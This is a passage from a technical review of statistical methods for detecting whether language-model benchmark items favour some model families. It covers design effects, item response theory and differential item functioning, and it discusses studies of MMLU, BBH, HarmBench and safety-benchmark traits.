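Doubling the number of models helps as much here as running the original models an unlimited number of times. On an item that every model either always passes or always fails, σ² is zero and extra runs add nothing. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) likewise note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries to a fixed model may reduce noise but don't create independent respondents.

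The worst mistake would be to treat the six runs as coming from 192 separate models. The calculated standard error would then be under 8 points instead of the true 14, and a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 29% of the time.

### Models that descend from one another

Even separate models often aren't independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, in *AI Cartography*. Many of the entries are modified versions of a few base models, made by training a model further, merging several models, or compressing one to save memory. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes estimates look too precise and pulls them towards the families with the most entries.

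Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If observations come in clusters of *m*, and ρ is the correlation within a cluster, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of observations by it gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, gives a real example. Its statistical tests treated 8,830 responses as independent, although the same 350 prompts recurred across models and settings. The correlation within a prompt was only 0.171, but the clusters were large, so the design effect was 5.15 and the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

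In that study the clusters were prompts, but the formula also applies to lineages of models. Suppose A's 21 models are seven lineages of three releases each, B's 11 are four lineages of about the same size, and results within a lineage correlate at 0.5. The design effect is about 2, so A has the equivalent of 10 or 11 independent models and B has five or six. The standard error rises from 19 points to 26, and a single test needs a gap of about 52 points.

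Developers' names are only a rough guide to which models are dependent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often 38 models agreed on wrong answers and inferred from their outputs how differently they generate text. Among 30 of the models, pairs that differed more on this inferred measure shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. Once the analysis accounted for this measure, an estimate of the models' ancestry had no detectable association with shared errors. So two models with different ancestors may still fail together, and an analyst who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

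The meaning of the standard error also depends on whether the analyst wants to generalize beyond the models tested. An exam board can treat this year's candidates as a sample of the people who might sit the exam, but nobody drew the models on a leaderboard from such a population. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes its model families as a working grouping rather than a probability sample. If an analyst only wants to describe the 32 models at hand, those models aren't a sample, and enough repeated runs will show how each one does on an item. Most people who worry about bias between families are making a stronger claim, that a defect affects the family as such and would therefore affect its next release too. The number of models matters for that claim.

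### Clustered abilities and mixed abilities

DIF tests need both families to have models at the same levels of ability. A leading developer's new releases may all score near the top of a benchmark while another family's models score in the middle. If only eight of A's 21 models and six of B's 11 overlap in ability, the standard error for those 14 models is 27 points. The Mantel-Haenszel test excludes any band that contains only one family. Logistic regression includes the models in those bands, but it assumes that its straight line continues where the other family has no models.

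Clustering is also a problem for item response theory (IRT), because the usual software assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by simulating response matrices under three common IRT models, using item properties and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true parameters and could compare four ways of recovering them: marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a neural network of the kind introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

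No method worked well in all 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. This is a problem for DIF analysis, which depends on item properties and has to estimate them separately for each family, from even fewer models. The simulated responses were also generated from an IRT model, which real responses may not fit.

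One reason they may not is that benchmarks often test several abilities at once. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Suppose an item depends on both strictness and truthfulness, so the log odds of passing are

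*a*<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + *d*.

If the analyst matches models on strictness, θ<sub>1</sub>, and family A is on average half a unit more truthful than family B, A's log odds will be 0.5*a*<sub>2</sub> higher than those of equally strict B models. The test may then flag the item even though nothing is wrong with it.

Matching AI models on every ability the items measure requires many models. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* is a method for identifying those abilities question by question, but dividing three abilities into three bands each makes 27 cells, too many for 32 models to fill usefully. Statistical models avoid the need for cells by making more assumptions. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) allows several abilities without assuming they are normally distributed, as benchmark data seem to require, but its simulations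 used 2,000 test-takers, far more than 32.

Extra abilities don't explain everything either. Hardy and colleagues tried six structures, including one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. In all six, some results were still related in ways the abilities couldn't account for.

### Remedies and their limits

Some of these problems have partial solutions. Textbook p-values rely on approximations that are poor in small samples, but an analyst can calculate p-values from a simulated null distribution instead. The analyst fits a model with no DIF to the real responses, generates thousands of artificial response matrices with the same number of models and items, and runs the DIF test on each. Recording the largest result from each matrix shows how large that result tends to be when no item is biased. This deals with small samples, items near the floor and multiple testing.

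A method based on simulation accounts for ancestry only if the simulation includes it. If the families are equally able, one could instead shuffle the family labels of the real models. With 21 models in one family and 11 in the other, there are about 129 million ways to do this. But if related models have to keep the same label, there are only 330 ways to label the 11 lineages. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/330, or about 0.003, which is far above the Bonferroni threshold for 400 items.

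Cross-fitting by owner addresses a different problem, which is that a model's own results help set the standard by which the analyst judges it. The analyst leaves out every model from one owner, estimates the items' difficulties from the rest, and checks whether the omitted models do worse on an item than those difficulties predict. Leaving out one model at a time wouldn't be enough, because the owner's other models would still influence the estimates. A cross-fitted study of five benchmarks applies this idea to model families. Owners are a sensible unit, since Hardy and colleagues found that information about who contributed a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than its architecture did. But two owners may have modified the same base model, and if two families dominate the data, leaving out one means judging it largely by the other.

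With so few models, some items will show huge gaps by chance. Penalised estimation pulls these gaps towards zero or another expected value. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) does this for agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) does it for item properties on safety benchmarks. Both use variational inference, one of the methods in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues.

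An analyst can penalise DIF in the same way. With a normal penalty, the adjusted estimate is

raw estimate × *v* / (*v* + SE²),

where *v* is the variance the analyst expects among true DIF effects. With 21 and 11 models and a pass rate near half, the standard error in log odds is about 0.74. If the expected standard deviation is 0.5, a raw difference of 1.5 shrinks to 0.47. On the ETS scale that takes the item from very large DIF to barely moderate. The correction is sensible on average, but it shrinks a real defect just as much as a lucky result. It also makes a choice about anchors without saying so. A normal penalty favours the description in which DIF averages zero, so in Wallin and Huang's example, where B is exactly as able as A, it would tend to credit B with an extra ability of 0.28.

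Better data would help more than better estimates. On multiple-choice questions, some systems report the probability a model gives to the correct option. This carries more information than a pass or failure, since probabilities of 0.9 and 0.55 might both count as a pass. Takayama and Shimizu combine both kinds of score in one IRT model. In their simulations, adding models with probability scores improved the estimates of item properties more efficiently than adding models with pass-or-fail results. But many commercial systems don't report these probabilities, and there is no simple probability to report for a model that reasons before answering. A probability score is also rather like the result of running a model many times, so it doesn't reduce the variation between models. And the combined IRT model assumes measurement invariance between the groups it combines, which is what a DIF analyst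 wants to test.

Pooling results from many evaluators adds models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and public repository for evaluation results. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. That averages only about nine results per model, and they are mostly totals. Item-level records are optional, and Batzner and colleagues say such data are rare in current reporting. By contrast, OpenEval, the repository that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) draws on, holds responses to individual items.

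Pooling can also introduce the bias it is supposed to detect. Batzner and colleagues note that evaluators have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The difference came from the evaluation software. If one evaluator supplies most of the Claude results and another most of the GPT results, a difference between the evaluators will look like a difference between the families. The repository records how each evaluator ran its tests when that information is available, so an analyst can at least look for this problem.

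The last option is to put the family into the statistical model. Cai and colleagues write a model's ability as

θ = α<sub>family</sub> + β*x*,

where *x* stands for features such as the model's size and the amount of training data, and α is whatever else the family's models have in common. They fitted this to 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They also prove that the estimates approach the truth as the number of families grows, even if each family stays small. That guarantee is worth less to someone comparing the handful of developers at the frontier. And α is a difference in ability, which is impact rather than DIF. To capture DIF, the model needs another term, δ, for each combination of item and family.

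An analyst with few models can't estimate every δ well, but might be able to estimate how much the δs vary overall. Suppose 400 items all have pass rates near half. If there is no DIF and the models are unrelated, chance alone should give the gaps between A and B a standard deviation of about 19 points. If the observed standard deviation is 26, the excess implies real gaps with a standard deviation of √(26² − 19²), or about 18 points, even if no single item is extreme enough to flag. But chance would also produce 26 points if the models came in the lineages of three described earlier. The analyst therefore needs to add a term for lineage, and has only 11 lineages to estimate it from.

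## Studies of item responses across model families

People have run thousands of openly downloadable models on the same benchmarks, which eases the shortage of test-takers. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used such results for the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether benchmark items treat model families differently. They asked whether a model with a narrow lead over one from another family, such as a Qwen model at 60.5% over a Llama model at 60%, would still lead if the benchmark kept only the items that treat the families most alike.

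### Choosing the items that treat families alike

The responses come from RouterEval, a public collection, and cover five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it asks | Items | Models with full results | Models ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 12,032 | 1,823 | 204 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | Reasoning puzzles | 5,761 | 3,811 | 497 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 14,042 | 5,000 | 673 |
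| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 10,042 | 5,000 | 673 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits an ambiguous sentence | 1,267 | 5,000 | 673 |

Zheng and Yang sorted the models into five families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi, by searching the models' names for those words. They dropped any model whose name matched none of the families or more than one. To keep prolific uploaders from dominating the data, they took at most five models per uploader in each family. They used only one of those in the rankings, the model closest to the uploader's median score in that family.

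They then cross-fitted by owner. They split the owners into two halves, used models from one half to choose which items to keep, and ranked models from the other half on those items. Then they swapped the halves and repeated the process.

To measure DIF, Zheng and Yang wrote the log odds that a model passes an item as

η + *d* + δ<sub>family</sub>,

where η is what the model's abilities contribute, and *d* and δ are again the item's easiness and the family's bonus or penalty. The ability part allows for many abilities at once. Nobody specified them in advance. Zheng and Yang looked for the patterns that best summarise which models pass which items (a singular value decomposition of the standardised response matrix) and gave each model a score on each pattern. They tried between one and 256 patterns and used the smallest number that predicted unseen responses about as well as the best. That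 was eight for WinoGrande and 128 for BBH and MMLU. Family labels played no part in this step.

The five δs on an item add up to zero, and a penalty shrinks each one towards zero. The item's DIF is the difference between the highest and lowest δ. If Qwen has +0.5, Llama −0.3, Gemma 0, and Mistral and Phi −0.1 each, the DIF is 0.8. A Qwen model's odds of passing the item are then about 2.2 (e<sup>0.8</sup>) times those of an equally able Llama model.

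Selecting items by DIF alone could change the benchmark in other ways, for example by removing most of the law questions or most of the hard ones. Zheng and Yang therefore divided the items by subject or task, divided each group into up to four levels of easiness, and kept the half of each resulting cell with the least DIF. They reweighted the retained items so that each cell counted as much as before, then purified the selection in three rounds.

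Even a random half of a benchmark will reorder some pairs of models with close scores, because different models do well on different questions. Zheng and Yang therefore also compared the low-DIF half with 1,000 random subsets that had the same number of items from each cell and the same weights.

The nearest earlier work, a student's final project for a graduate course on AI measurement at Stanford, lacks that baseline. Liu (2026) used DIF to select BBH items and, according to Zheng and Yang's summary, found that the selection changed the gap between held-out Llama and Qwen models. Without matched random subsets, it's hard to know how much of such a change comes from DIF and how much from having fewer or different questions. Another project from the same course, by Xu (2026), examined whether IRT parameters stay stable across model generations and architecture families on the Open LLM Leaderboard,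 but didn't test how changing the set of items affects scores.

### Stable rankings, unstable close calls

The rankings as a whole barely changed. Kendall's τ<sub>b</sub>, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was between .900 and .948. Only 2.5 to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order.

Close pairs were another matter. Zheng and Yang called two models near-tied if they came from different owners and different families and scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark:

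| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on the low-DIF half | Reversed on a random half (median) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 points |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 points |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 points |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF half did, which gives a p-value of 1/1001, the smallest the test allows. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of items. It could still depend on the choice of models, because the test used the same models throughout.

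A reversal rate near 50% shows that the two halves of the benchmark rank close models differently. It doesn't show which half is right, so it doesn't prove that the full benchmark gets half of these comparisons wrong. The gap between two models on a benchmark is roughly the average of their gaps on its two halves. If A leads B by half a point overall but trails by two points on the low-DIF half, A must lead by about three points on the other half. When two models are nearly tied overall, any split that separates their strengths from their weaknesses will put each model ahead on one half.

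A supplementary test by Zheng and Yang fits this. They replaced each low-DIF item with a different item from the same cell that they had originally left out. On MMLU, the replacement set reversed 43.0% of near ties, slightly more than the low-DIF set had.

The reversal rates also give a rough estimate of how many points the gaps between models changed. The estimate assumes that moving to half of the benchmark changes each pair's gap by a normally distributed amount, and that the original gaps are spread evenly. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed on the low-DIF half and 4.5% on a typical random half. This implies that the changes on the low-DIF half had a standard deviation of about three points. The same calculation gives about two points for BBH and MMLU and one for HellaSwag. For random halves of these four benchmarks, it gives between 0.3 and 0.7 points. So a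 half-point lead is weak evidence of which of two models from different families would lead on the low-DIF items, while a ten-point lead would hold.

WinoGrande showed no excess, but the test might have missed a real DIF effect there. WinoGrande has so few items that taking a random half of them is enough to shift the gaps by about 1.3 points. On the same assumptions, a DIF effect as large as HellaSwag's would have raised WinoGrande's reversal rate by only about two points.

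### How much of this is about families

After their main analysis, Zheng and Yang checked near-tied pairs of models from the same family but different owners. On the four benchmarks with an excess, these pairs also reversed more often on the low-DIF half than on random subsets, by about ten points. DIF between families should not affect same-family pairs, so the low-DIF half appears to differ from a random half in some other way too. The table subtracts this general effect and also gives the main result under a second way of estimating ability. All figures are percentage points.

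| Benchmark | Excess, different families | Excess, same family | Extra for different families | Excess, different families, second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 28.6 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 16.9 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 24.4 | 10.3 | 13.9 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 19.5 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

Roughly 40 to 60% of the excess is specific to pairs from different families. The rest probably arises because individual models also differ on the items on which families differ, for other reasons such as how their owners modified them. Removing those items therefore changes comparisons within a family too.

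The second estimator, a multidimensional logistic IRT model, fits abilities and item properties directly to the passes and failures instead of working from the standardised matrix. The excess remained on the same four benchmarks but fell by more than half on BBH and MMLU. WinoGrande's excess of 2.7 points was still not significant (p = .087).

Zheng and Yang didn't repeat the same-family comparison with this estimator, so the argument is incomplete. If the general effect stayed at ten points, it would account for the whole excess on BBH and MMLU. It probably shrank too, but nobody has measured by how much. The evidence for a separate family effect is strongest on MMLU-Pro, where the excess is large under both estimators, though MMLU-Pro also has by far the fewest near-tied pairs.

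Items that are worse at telling strong models from weak ones produce noisier rankings, so Zheng and Yang drew new random subsets that also matched the low-DIF half on discrimination. The excess was still 14.2 to 24.0 points, so lower discrimination alone does not explain it. The excess also remained significant on the same four benchmarks when they varied the set of models in nine ways, such as allowing only one model per owner in each family, excluding merged and distilled models, or leaving out each family in turn. WinoGrande showed a significant excess only when they left out Mistral. All of these checks used the first estimator.

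The family patterns also reappeared when Zheng and Yang split the owners into two halves and estimated the patterns separately in each. For a typical family, the correlation between the two sets of δs ranged from .31 on HellaSwag to .59 on BBH. Between 31.5 and 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The same family benefited most in both halves for 44 to 73% of these shared items. All these figures were higher than in any of 500 random reshufflings of the items.

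This is good evidence that the δs aren't just noise and don't come from a few unusual uploaders. But owners who start from the same base model aren't independent, so agreement between owners of Llama derivatives doesn't show that the next Llama, trained from scratch, would have trouble with the same items. The patterns also don't necessarily affect rankings. They also replicated on WinoGrande, but the low-DIF half of its items reversed no more near ties than a random half.

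Each of the five model families scored higher on the low-DIF half of at least one benchmark than on the whole benchmark, and lower on the low-DIF half of at least one other. Gemma models scored on average 2.04 points higher on the low-DIF half of MMLU but 0.51 points lower on that of HellaSwag. Llama models lost 1.48 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.14 on WinoGrande. If these shifts reflect bias at all, the bias depends on the benchmark, so adding a fixed number of points to a family's scores can't correct it.

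### Looking for a cause

Zheng and Yang looked for features that the high-DIF items had in common. From each benchmark they took 50 items that were in the top fifth for DIF in both halves of owners, and matched each with a lower-DIF item from the same cell. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 labelled all 500 items for ten features, such as quantitative reasoning, wordplay, negation or code, without being told which items had high DIF.

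None of the ten features explained the differential item functioning (DIF). The biggest difference was in spatial or temporal reasoning, which was less common in the high-DIF items by 9.6 percentage points in GPT-5.5's labels and 0.8 points in GPT-5.4's. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Knowing which model family an item favoured didn't help explain the DIF either.

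These labels were broad, and no human expert checked them. The two models received only the text of each question, and their task was to describe it rather than solve it, so they couldn't have detected a wrong answer key or a pattern in which answers were correct.

Patterns of that last kind do exist in BBH. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on the same 5,761 BBH items. They compared individual models rather than families. In their latent space item response model (LSIRM), the log odds of a pass are

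θ + *d* − distance,

where θ and *d* are ability and easiness as before, and the distance is the gap between the model and the item on a two-dimensional map. The fitting procedure places a model close to the items on which it does better than its ability and their easiness would predict. Items that suit the same models therefore end up near one another.

On this map, items from one task often separated according to their correct answer. The clearest case is Web of Lies, a set of 250 puzzles about who is telling the truth, where the answer is "Yes" for 122 and "No" for 128. The model BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. A model that always gave the same answer would get exactly these results, but this pattern can't be seen from the two models' similar overall scores of 49% and 51%.

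Both models have "Gemma" in their names, so Zheng and Yang's sorting rule would put them in one family. Their opposite habits therefore can't be a family trait. They show how nearly tied models from the same family could swap ranks when the selection of items changes. Habits like these may be part of the general effect that Zheng and Yang found within families.

To see how much such habits matter, Luo and colleagues added a term for each model's tendency to do better or worse depending on which answer is correct. They ranked the models with and without that term's contribution to the score. A modified version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Leaving out the term's contribution moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. These are extreme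 cases, as the median model moved 61 places out of 1,348.

The size of these rank changes depends on the setup of the statistical model. When Luo and colleagues let each AI model's answer habits differ from task to task, the median change fell to 22 places, and the two examples ended up 615th and 229th.

Some of the answer pattern comes from the way evaluators score multiple-choice questions. An evaluator can check which option's letter the model assigns the highest probability, or which option's full text. In a separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only the scoring method. Scoring the letters made items with the same correct answer cluster more tightly on the map. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that an item's nearest neighbours all share its answer, clustering increased by 0.09, or by 0.06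 without the weakest model. The effect is small, but it shows that a scoring choice unrelated to a question's content can alter which models get it right.

When Luo and colleagues reassigned the letters but left the options in the same order, the models stayed with the same option 57% of the time and with the same letter only 19% of the time. A preference for certain letters therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern. Since the options hadn't moved, some models may have been favouring a position in the list.

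The same experiment gives reason for caution about removing such effects statistically. After the estimated letter effect was subtracted, the correlation between the ranking of 17 models and their ranking under full-text scoring fell from .98 to .88. If the letters distort the ranking, the subtraction should have raised the correlation. Full-text scoring isn't a perfect standard, but the adjusted ranking clearly wasn't a substitute for running the evaluation differently. The same caution applies to the low-DIF halves, and Zheng and Yang say that their results don't justify deleting the high-DIF items.

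### Bias or real differences in ability

The δs in the main study are only as accurate as the adjustment for ability. The effect of any skill it misses can be mistaken for DIF, and this is likely when developers train on different material. Sühr and colleagues argue in *Position* that fine-tuning a model to do better on legal questions doesn't increase its general intelligence, so a benchmark like MMLU may not measure the same thing in models with different training.

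In the three benchmarks that are divided into subjects or tasks, Zheng and Yang took the groups of items on which a family did unusually well or badly in one half of the owners and checked them in the other half. The family deviated in the same direction in 58 of 60 checks. Differences in training would be expected to produce strengths and weaknesses that cover a whole subject. Scattered mistakes in individual questions would be less likely to do so, although a scoring rule that suits one family could if it applied to a whole task.

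An adjustment can also remove too much. With 128 patterns available, one of them may largely separate Qwen models from Llama models, even though the procedure wasn't given the family labels. A fault that lowers Llama models' scores on hundreds of items would then look like a lack of ability, and the δs would be too small.

Zheng and Yang tried to control for abilities more directly by replacing low-DIF items with others that were similarly easy and drew on nearly the same mix of abilities. Under a strict definition of similarity, the items they could replace carried only 0.2% of the scoring weight on MMLU-Pro, 0.1% on BBH and less than 0.01% on MMLU. On HellaSwag the share was 13% and the excess practically disappeared, but many of the replacements differed little in DIF from the originals. With a looser definition, the share on HellaSwag rose to 31% and an excess of 6.9 points remained.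 For the other three benchmarks with an excess, nobody knows whether it would remain if abilities were held constant.

The family labels are also rough. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B would count as a Llama model, although DeepSeek trained it further on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. A family name can stand for an architecture, a base model, a set of training data or the habits of the people who modify the model, and the analysis can't separate these. The analysis also covers only open-weight families and leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini, the families in most frontier comparisons.

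The benchmarks also differ greatly from agent tasks. Their questions have short, fixed answers, so the data can't contain the faults most likely to affect one developer's agents and not another's, such as a package missing from a container or a scaffold crash. Zheng and Yang didn't check the 43,144 items for errors, so a high-DIF item might have a wrong answer key, or it might be a sound question on a subject that one developer's training data covered well.

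## Whether a flagged item is a defective item

A DIF test flags an item when models from one family pass it more often than equally able models from another. A defect can cause this, but so can at least three other things. Suppose a task asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet, and family B's models do worse on it than their overall scores predict:

| Possible cause | What might have happened | What would support it |
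|---|---|---|
| Defect | The container lacks a package that B's scaffold needs | The gap closes once somebody repairs the task |
| Second ability | The task also requires reading a chart, and B's models are worse at charts | B does worse on other chart tasks too |
| Training on the item | A's models saw the task and its solution in training | A's lead disappears on a freshly written version |
| Chance | A's models had a lucky run, or the few models tested are unusual | The gap disappears with new runs or new models |

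All the supporting evidence in the last column comes from outside the flagged item's own responses.

### One score for several abilities

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether HarmBench measures a single trait, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. HarmBench has three types of item. Standard items are direct requests, contextual items put the request in a longer scenario, and copyright items ask for protected text such as song lyrics. The data covered 81 models and 398 items. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judged each response, and a model passed only if both gave it the top score.

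For the DIF analysis, Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel test with three ability bands. They set the cut-off from the largest results in 5,000 simulated response matrices without DIF, so that the chance of any false flag would be 5%. They also ran a penalised logistic regression as a check.

| Basis for matching models | Mantel-Haenszel flags | Logistic regression flags |
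|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| A separate score for each of the three item types | 1 | 2 |
| A separate score for each of seven kinds of harm | 2 | 5 |

Matching models on a single total score can lead the test to flag sound items. Suppose a benchmark has 200 standard items and 100 copyright items. A model from family A passes 160 standard items and 40 copyright items, while a model from family B passes 120 and 80. Both score 200, so an analyst who matches on the total treats them as equally able. The standard items then appear to favor A unfairly by 20 percentage points, and the copyright items appear to favor B unfairly by 40. With enough models like these, the test would flag items of both types. If the analyst matches on the copyright score instead, B's model is compared with family A models that also pass 80 copyright items, and the gap on those items disappears.

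The HarmBench responses seem to depend on more than one ability. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. The best statistical model with one ability had a log-loss, a measure of prediction error, of 0.322, while a model with a separate ability for each item type had a log-loss of 0.258. Ability on copyright items was the most distinct, correlating at only 0.45 with ability on standard items, while standard and contextual abilities correlated at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing lyrics depends mostly on what an AI model memorised in training, not on whether it judges the request harmful. Separate abilities for standard and contextual items still predicted better after they removed the copyright items, so copyright isn't the whole explanation.

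With that cut-off, luck in individual responses is unlikely to explain 13 flags. But the simulations treated the models as independent, and Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that models from one developer share training pipelines, which may have inflated the number of flags. A stricter cut-off doesn't explain the drop from 13 flags to 1. The cut-offs for separate item types should have been easier to reach, because the largest of 100 or 200 chance results is usually smaller than the largest of 398.

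Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models, which people can use only through a developer's service, with open ones. The closed models had a mean score of 0.776 and the open ones 0.507, but neither test flagged any items, whichever score was used to match the models. Impact, a real difference in ability between the groups, would produce this result, but so would a fault that lowered the open models' scores by about the same amount on every item.

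The narrower matching has a similar weakness. If the judges tended to reject the way Anthropic's models decline to reproduce lyrics, the fault would look like low copyright ability, and no copyright item would stand out. Stewart and colleagues give this as their main caveat, because the ability estimates use the same items as the test and can therefore absorb real differences between developers. One of the two judges was an OpenAI model, so possible bias in the grading is worth checking. The fall in the number of flags could therefore reflect either a second ability or a fault shared by a whole type of item.

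### Intended and unintended abilities

Even when a second ability causes an item's DIF, whether the item is defective depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) studied 42,180 English and mathematics questions from American school tests. They trained language models to predict an item's DIF from its wording, then looked for the words that most influenced the predictions. Many of the words belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Removing such questions would make the groups' results more alike but would also remove part of the syllabus. The models explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared. Still, Maeda and Lu think expert reviews of flagged questions may so often be inconclusive because the questions cover intended topics and have no fault to find.

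School tests have a written plan that lists those topics. The intended content of an AI benchmark is often much vaguer, so it helps to find out which abilities its items draw on. Ai2 applied BenchMIRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Without information about each benchmark's purpose, the method found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. It grouped HarmBench's standard and contextual items with safety, while the copyright items leaned towards general reasoning.

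BBQ, a test of social stereotyping usually counted as a safety benchmark, is a clearer case of a benchmark that measures an unintended ability. Models' BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with their reasoning ability and hardly at all with their safety. One question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model that confuses the two may get it wrong even if it has no age bias. An analyst who matched models on safety might therefore find DIF on such questions in favour of a family that was good at reasoning. The flags would point to a real problem for anyone using BBQ to compare bias, even if every answer in the key were correct. Ai2 says more cautiously that its findings don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed.

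Scores on some sound benchmarks are negatively correlated. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of eight safety benchmarks, a single trait explained only 47% of the variance between models' abilities, compared with 77% for three traits. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that sound harmful (the correlation was around −0.7). If a strictly refusing family is compared with other models that have the same average safety score, it will therefore do better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard. Matching models on that average could cause items in both benchmarks to be flagged.

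But a trait found this way isn't necessarily an ability. One of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' three traits, "contextual harm", is defined mainly by two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that used simple text matching to grade responses. The trait may therefore partly reflect how models word their refusals, which would be a grading fault spread over hundreds of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the trait names summarise statistical patterns and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

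### Checking flags against expert review

An obvious way to find out whether flagged items are defective is to read them. Two large studies have done this, although they flagged items for a reason other than DIF.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assumed that a benchmark's average score measures one ability. If so, models that pass one question should be more likely to pass any other. They measured this with the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each pass or failure as the result of a hidden continuous score and estimates how strongly two questions' hidden scores are related. They averaged each question's correlations with all the others, and experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid because of ambiguous wording,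 a wrong answer key or faulty grading.

One invalid question shows why the correlation can turn negative. The question, from a safety benchmark, is a request in heavy slang for a story about a scheming businesswoman, who is called a "bird". Models that take the word literally write about an actual bird. This avoids the offensive stereotype, so they score better than models that understood the request.

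The method misses some faults. An earlier audit of 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had found 88 that were invalid. Truong and colleagues tried three related statistics on these questions, and no single one found all 88. Their expert also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier audit had missed.

The 84% also needs a baseline. When Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, without selecting suspicious ones, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading. For example, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". On a benchmark like that, about 30% of questions flagged at random would be invalid.

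Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items on which stronger models do worse. They had 114 models answer 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items were factual multiple-choice questions, and others asked which of several responses was best. Their IRT model adds a floor, *c*, and a ceiling, *d*, to the two-parameter curve:

P(*Y* = 1 | θ) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>).

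The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the answer key. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the responses:

Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1),

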